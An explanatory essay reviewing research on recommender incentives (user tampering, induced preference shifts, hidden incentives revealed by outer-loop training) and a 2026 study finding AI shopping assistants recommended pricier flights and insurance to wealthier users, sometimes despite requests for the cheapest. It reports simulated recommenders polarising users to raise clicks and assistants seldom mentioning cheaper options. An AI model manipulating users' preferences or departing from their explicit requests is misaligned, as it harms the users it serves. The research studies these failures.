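Krueger and colleagues study recommenders scored on how accurately they predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. The effect isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing collisions, which is its purpose. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues describe the changes caused by manipulative news recommendations as "misaligned" with the goal of predicting existing users' interests better. Here "misaligned" describes changes in the users, rather than a contract, a metric or a system.

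They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learning program with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the program actually does so. In the example, the incentive to annoy the reader is present whichever program runs the feed, but it is not revealed to the program that optimises only for the next click.

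Krueger and colleagues built a game to find out what reveals a hidden incentive. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the program to learn only from the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperating represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up something now to change the conditions the program will face later.

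Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always defected, as intended. The experiment then added an *outer loop*, which trains many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from the current round. But a program that had happened to cooperate earlier was receiving the benefit when the outer loop compared scores, so the outer loop tended to copy it. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although nobody had changed the reward.

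The outer loop could have this effect even when it compared scores after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, had a similar problem without any outer loop. Its cooperation mostly followed cooperation and its defection mostly followed defection, so cooperating could look about as good as defecting even for the current round. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

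Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the programs through separate copies of the game, so that one program's sacrifice benefits whichever program comes next. This reduced cooperation to near its ordinary level in most versions of the game, though cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some runs with only ten programs.

Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often while others gradually leave. Users therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment tests whether the outer loop makes them change more. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. But at the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%,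 and less change when it was below.

Engineers do much the same job as an automatic outer loop when they run several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the most clicks. If each version keeps the same users throughout the test, the engineers may favour a version that has made its users easier to predict, even if every version optimises only for the next click.

### An incentive that nobody receives

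*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely what it means for a program to have an incentive to change its users. It represents the problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node stands for the program's decision, another for the quantity it should maximise, and the rest for everything in between. In the paper's example, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the reader's opinions.

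The program has an *instrumental control incentive* over her opinions if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative choice of posts $d$ for which

$$E_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,]\;\neq\;E_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid o\,]$$

Here $U$ is the number of clicks, $o$ is what the program observes, and $X_d$ is the opinions the reader would have held if the program had chosen $d$. The formula keeps the posts from the best plan but gives the reader the opinions that other posts would have produced. In the example, the best plan earns 5.2 clicks. If the reader saw the same ten posts but held the opinions she would have had after only left-wing posts, she would click 0.3 + 2.8 = 3.1 times. Since 3.1 differs from 5.2, the incentive exists.

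Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when some chain of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the clicks. The earlier *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that incentives should predict behaviour, and so should concern only what a program can influence. This excludes the reader's original opinions, which affect her clicks but which no choice of posts can alter.

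Like the repairer's fee, this incentive exists before anybody responds to it. The fee influences the repairer because he wants money, whereas the click count shapes the program because training keeps whatever behaviour raises it, even if nobody receives or enjoys the clicks. Changing how the score is calculated affects a finished program only if someone retrains it.

Everitt and colleagues compare their work with mechanism design, where the main difficulty is that people have private information or preferences. In their own work, the main difficulty is tracing what causes what, which they note is of little interest to most of mechanism design. Their diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is.

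The proposed remedy for the feed is to reward the program for the clicks expected from the reader as she originally was, as predicted by a separate model of her preferences. The plan with three right-wing posts then scores 3.1 and a plan of ten left-wing posts scores 4, so annoying her no longer gives the program a higher score. The reward must be based on the original reader, because a model fitted to her later clicks would count her annoyance as a preference.

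But people's interests also change for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that if a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system tied to an old model of her will keep showing her too little of it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the remedy by training a program only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through things like political beliefs. They call such things "delicate" because it is hard to write down a reward for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A program trained this way may still change people's beliefs by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove that it is unlikely to.

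They also call influence "intentional" if the program has an incentive to exert it and does so. By that definition, the long-sighted feed annoys the reader intentionally. They deliberately leave the program's inner workings out of the definition, so accepting it doesn't require believing that the program represents the reader's anger or wants it.

### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same kind of diagram to define *user tampering*, in which a recommender manipulates users' opinions to raise long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if changing opinions could increase the reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

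Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a Q-learning program that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this heavily simplified rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

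The program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked. It then recommended mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half switched to left-wing posts, which they by then clicked on often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist posts throughout, because the simulation offered no way to polarise him. It behaved the same way with users who were not part of the training.

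Yet tampering gained the program little. A crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best record earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat this as a further reason for concern, because their program kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a fairly harmless one was almost as good. The similar rewards also suggest that a company in this position would lose little by forbidding tampering, so its commercial interest would be a poor explanation for the tampering.

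The harm is greater in the simulation from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulated users gradually move towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues compare a recommender that considers only the next choice with one that plans for long-term engagement. They also train a long-term recommender with a penalty for pushing a user's preferences away from her starting preferences and from those she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random. They call the latter "natural", because random items approximate having no recommender.

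| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users chose items that had negative value to them by either of the other standards. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it left the penalised system with less engagement than the one that looked only one choice ahead. A company paid for engagement might well refuse to add the penalty.

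The recommender that optimised only for the next choice also moved users towards the more predictable preferences, though less strongly. Its objective did not include users' later behaviour, so this shift was a side effect. Shortening a recommender's horizon can therefore remove the incentive to change users' preferences without preventing the change.

### Evidence from real platforms

None of these simulations shows that a real platform has manipulated its users' preferences to raise engagement. In each, the researchers built in the ways that recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows what can happen but reveals less about what would happen on a real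 platform. Large platforms have adopted the relevant methods, though. Both papers cite work from Facebook or its parent company on recommenders or related systems that learn by trial and error, and Carroll and colleagues also mention YouTube.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a working platform, which temporarily ran a content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. People exposed to the campaign behaved differently, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the feed became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. Changes in the categories of content shown help distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the campaign simply persuaded people or caught their attention because it was new.

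The platform's staff ran the campaign, and nobody intended the rise in engagement. But the initial change in behaviour came from the campaign, not from a recommender that had learned to cause it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a real recommender can make a temporary change in its users last, though it doesn't show a recommender giving up clicks now to make users more likely to click later.

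A direct test would randomly assign people to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender with the same metric, then offer everyone the same neutral selection to see whether the two groups' preferences had diverged. This would be difficult for outsiders to run. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on real platforms are more realistic than simulations but face restrictive company policies and short observation periods.

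### Dearer flights for richer users

A conflict of interest is easy to find when a shop steers its customers. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests AI agents that shop on a person's behalf in artificial marketplaces that promote certain products. The promoted products never include the best one for the user, so the marketplace's interests conflict with the user's by design. Any steering comes from the marketplace, not from the agent the user chose to help her.

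Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, found steering where nobody had set up a conflict of interest. They ran 325,000 experiments on 13 AI models acting as personal shopping assistants. The assistants recommended five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200. Prices were the same for everybody, no seller paid for promotion, and nobody told the assistants to consider how much the user could afford. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request.

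Priyanshu and colleagues created 32 synthetic users by combining two levels each of finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. For each model, they compared the average prices of the options recommended to the 16 wealthy users with those recommended to the 16 poor ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps among the results they considered reliable, at \$198 for flights and \$284 a month for insurance. Averaged across models, giving the assistant information about the user raised recommended flight prices by \$85 for wealthy users and lowered them by \$51 for poor ones, compared with giving it none.

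The assistants could also work out wealth from emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was \$248 when it could open only two emails and \$59 when it could open all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that assistants allowed to open only a few emails tend to choose the financial ones first, so they read little else that would dilute the financial information.

When the researchers hid users' financial details, the flight gaps for all 13 models fell to between −\$11 and \$17. The experiment's design almost guarantees this. The wealthy and poor groups contain the same mix of jobs, neighbourhoods, health and life events, so an assistant without the financial details can't tell the groups apart. It might still recommend more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers, but this measure wouldn't detect that. In real life, jobs and neighbourhoods correlate with wealth, so hiding financial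 details might narrow the gaps much less.

Hiding users' employment didn't help, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it increased the insurance gap from \$122 to \$171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues take this as a sign that assistants infer wealth from the remaining details. But that test still included the financial details, so the assistant may simply have given them more weight.

They say that a price gap alone has no clear implication for welfare. A wealthy traveller who asks for "a flight" may welcome a better seat, and a poor one may welcome a cheap ticket. The effect on welfare is easier to judge when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging \$336 to wealthy users and \$128 to poor ones, a gap of \$208. GPT-5's gap was \$21 and Claude Opus 4.8's was \$20, so the model with the largest overall gaps treated the two groups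 almost alike when the instruction was clear. Most of its overall gap probably came from less specific requests.

A price limit of \$200 brought the flight gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the cheapest flight cost \$91, so any two flights within the limit could differ in price by at most \$109.

### What would tell the explanations apart

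Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation" and compare it to surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to charge people different prices. But they treat an assistant as something that turns information about a user into recommended prices, without assuming that it has intentions or a utility function. Misalignment in this sense is a regular pattern of behaviour that fails the user's request. Researchers can establish this pattern just by changing the user's wealth while keeping the request the same. They may also learn which information it depends on by hiding her finances or setting a price limit, but they can't tell from these tests why the model behaves as it does.

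A flawed training signal is one possible cause. The companies may have rewarded answers that seemed tailored to the user, teaching the models to tailor answers even when somebody wanted the cheapest flight. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model might interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford. They also found that models from different companies tended to recommend more expensive flights to the same users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 among the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. Similar training would explain that pattern better than several companies separately deciding to sell expensive flights.

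The study didn't examine training, though. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model the same way, except that one loses reward whenever it departs from an explicit request. If the gap shrank only in that copy, and did so even for purchases that the extra training left out, such as hotels, the training signal would be the likely cause.

Researchers have already done experiments of this kind on the simulated recommenders. Carroll and colleagues changed the metric and got different behaviour from the same learning method, while Krueger and colleagues kept the reward and changed the training procedure. If users change less when the planning horizon is shortened, the long-term recommender was probably changing them because that raised later engagement, and any change that remains is more likely to be a side effect. The horizon matters less for the shopping assistants,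 since each experiment ended with a single set of recommendations and involved no later purchases.

Changing the payoffs tests the ordinary economic explanation. If an airline started paying an assistant's maker a commission, and the maker then adjusted the software to recommend more expensive flights, the maker's incentives would explain the change. In the shopping experiments, the gap appeared without any commission.

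Better evidence for a goal would be a system reaching the same result another way after researchers had blocked its first route. Suppose they took Kasirzadeh and Evans's finished program and altered the simulated users so that opposing posts no longer polarised them. A system that aimed at clicks and understood how it was getting them would stop recommending those posts once they had become useless, and would look for another method. The finished program chooses each recommendation by applying a fixed rule to records of past clicks, so it would probably keep recommending them for a while. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation uses a different test. It removes the effect on users *before* training, so it shows only what the training took advantage of.

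Researchers could test a shopping assistant by removing every expensive flight from the list and checking whether it started to push paid extras on wealthy users, or invented reasons for them to spend more. Nobody has reported such a test on these assistants. Priyanshu and colleagues found that the assistants seldom told wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest flight that a cheaper one was available. The assistants could have been concealing it, but they could equally have been brief because nobody had asked them to explain their choices. Looking up someone's finances isn't good evidence of a plan either. GPT-5-nano did so in 87% of the relevant experiments, yet its flight recommendations for wealthy and poor users differed by only \$13.
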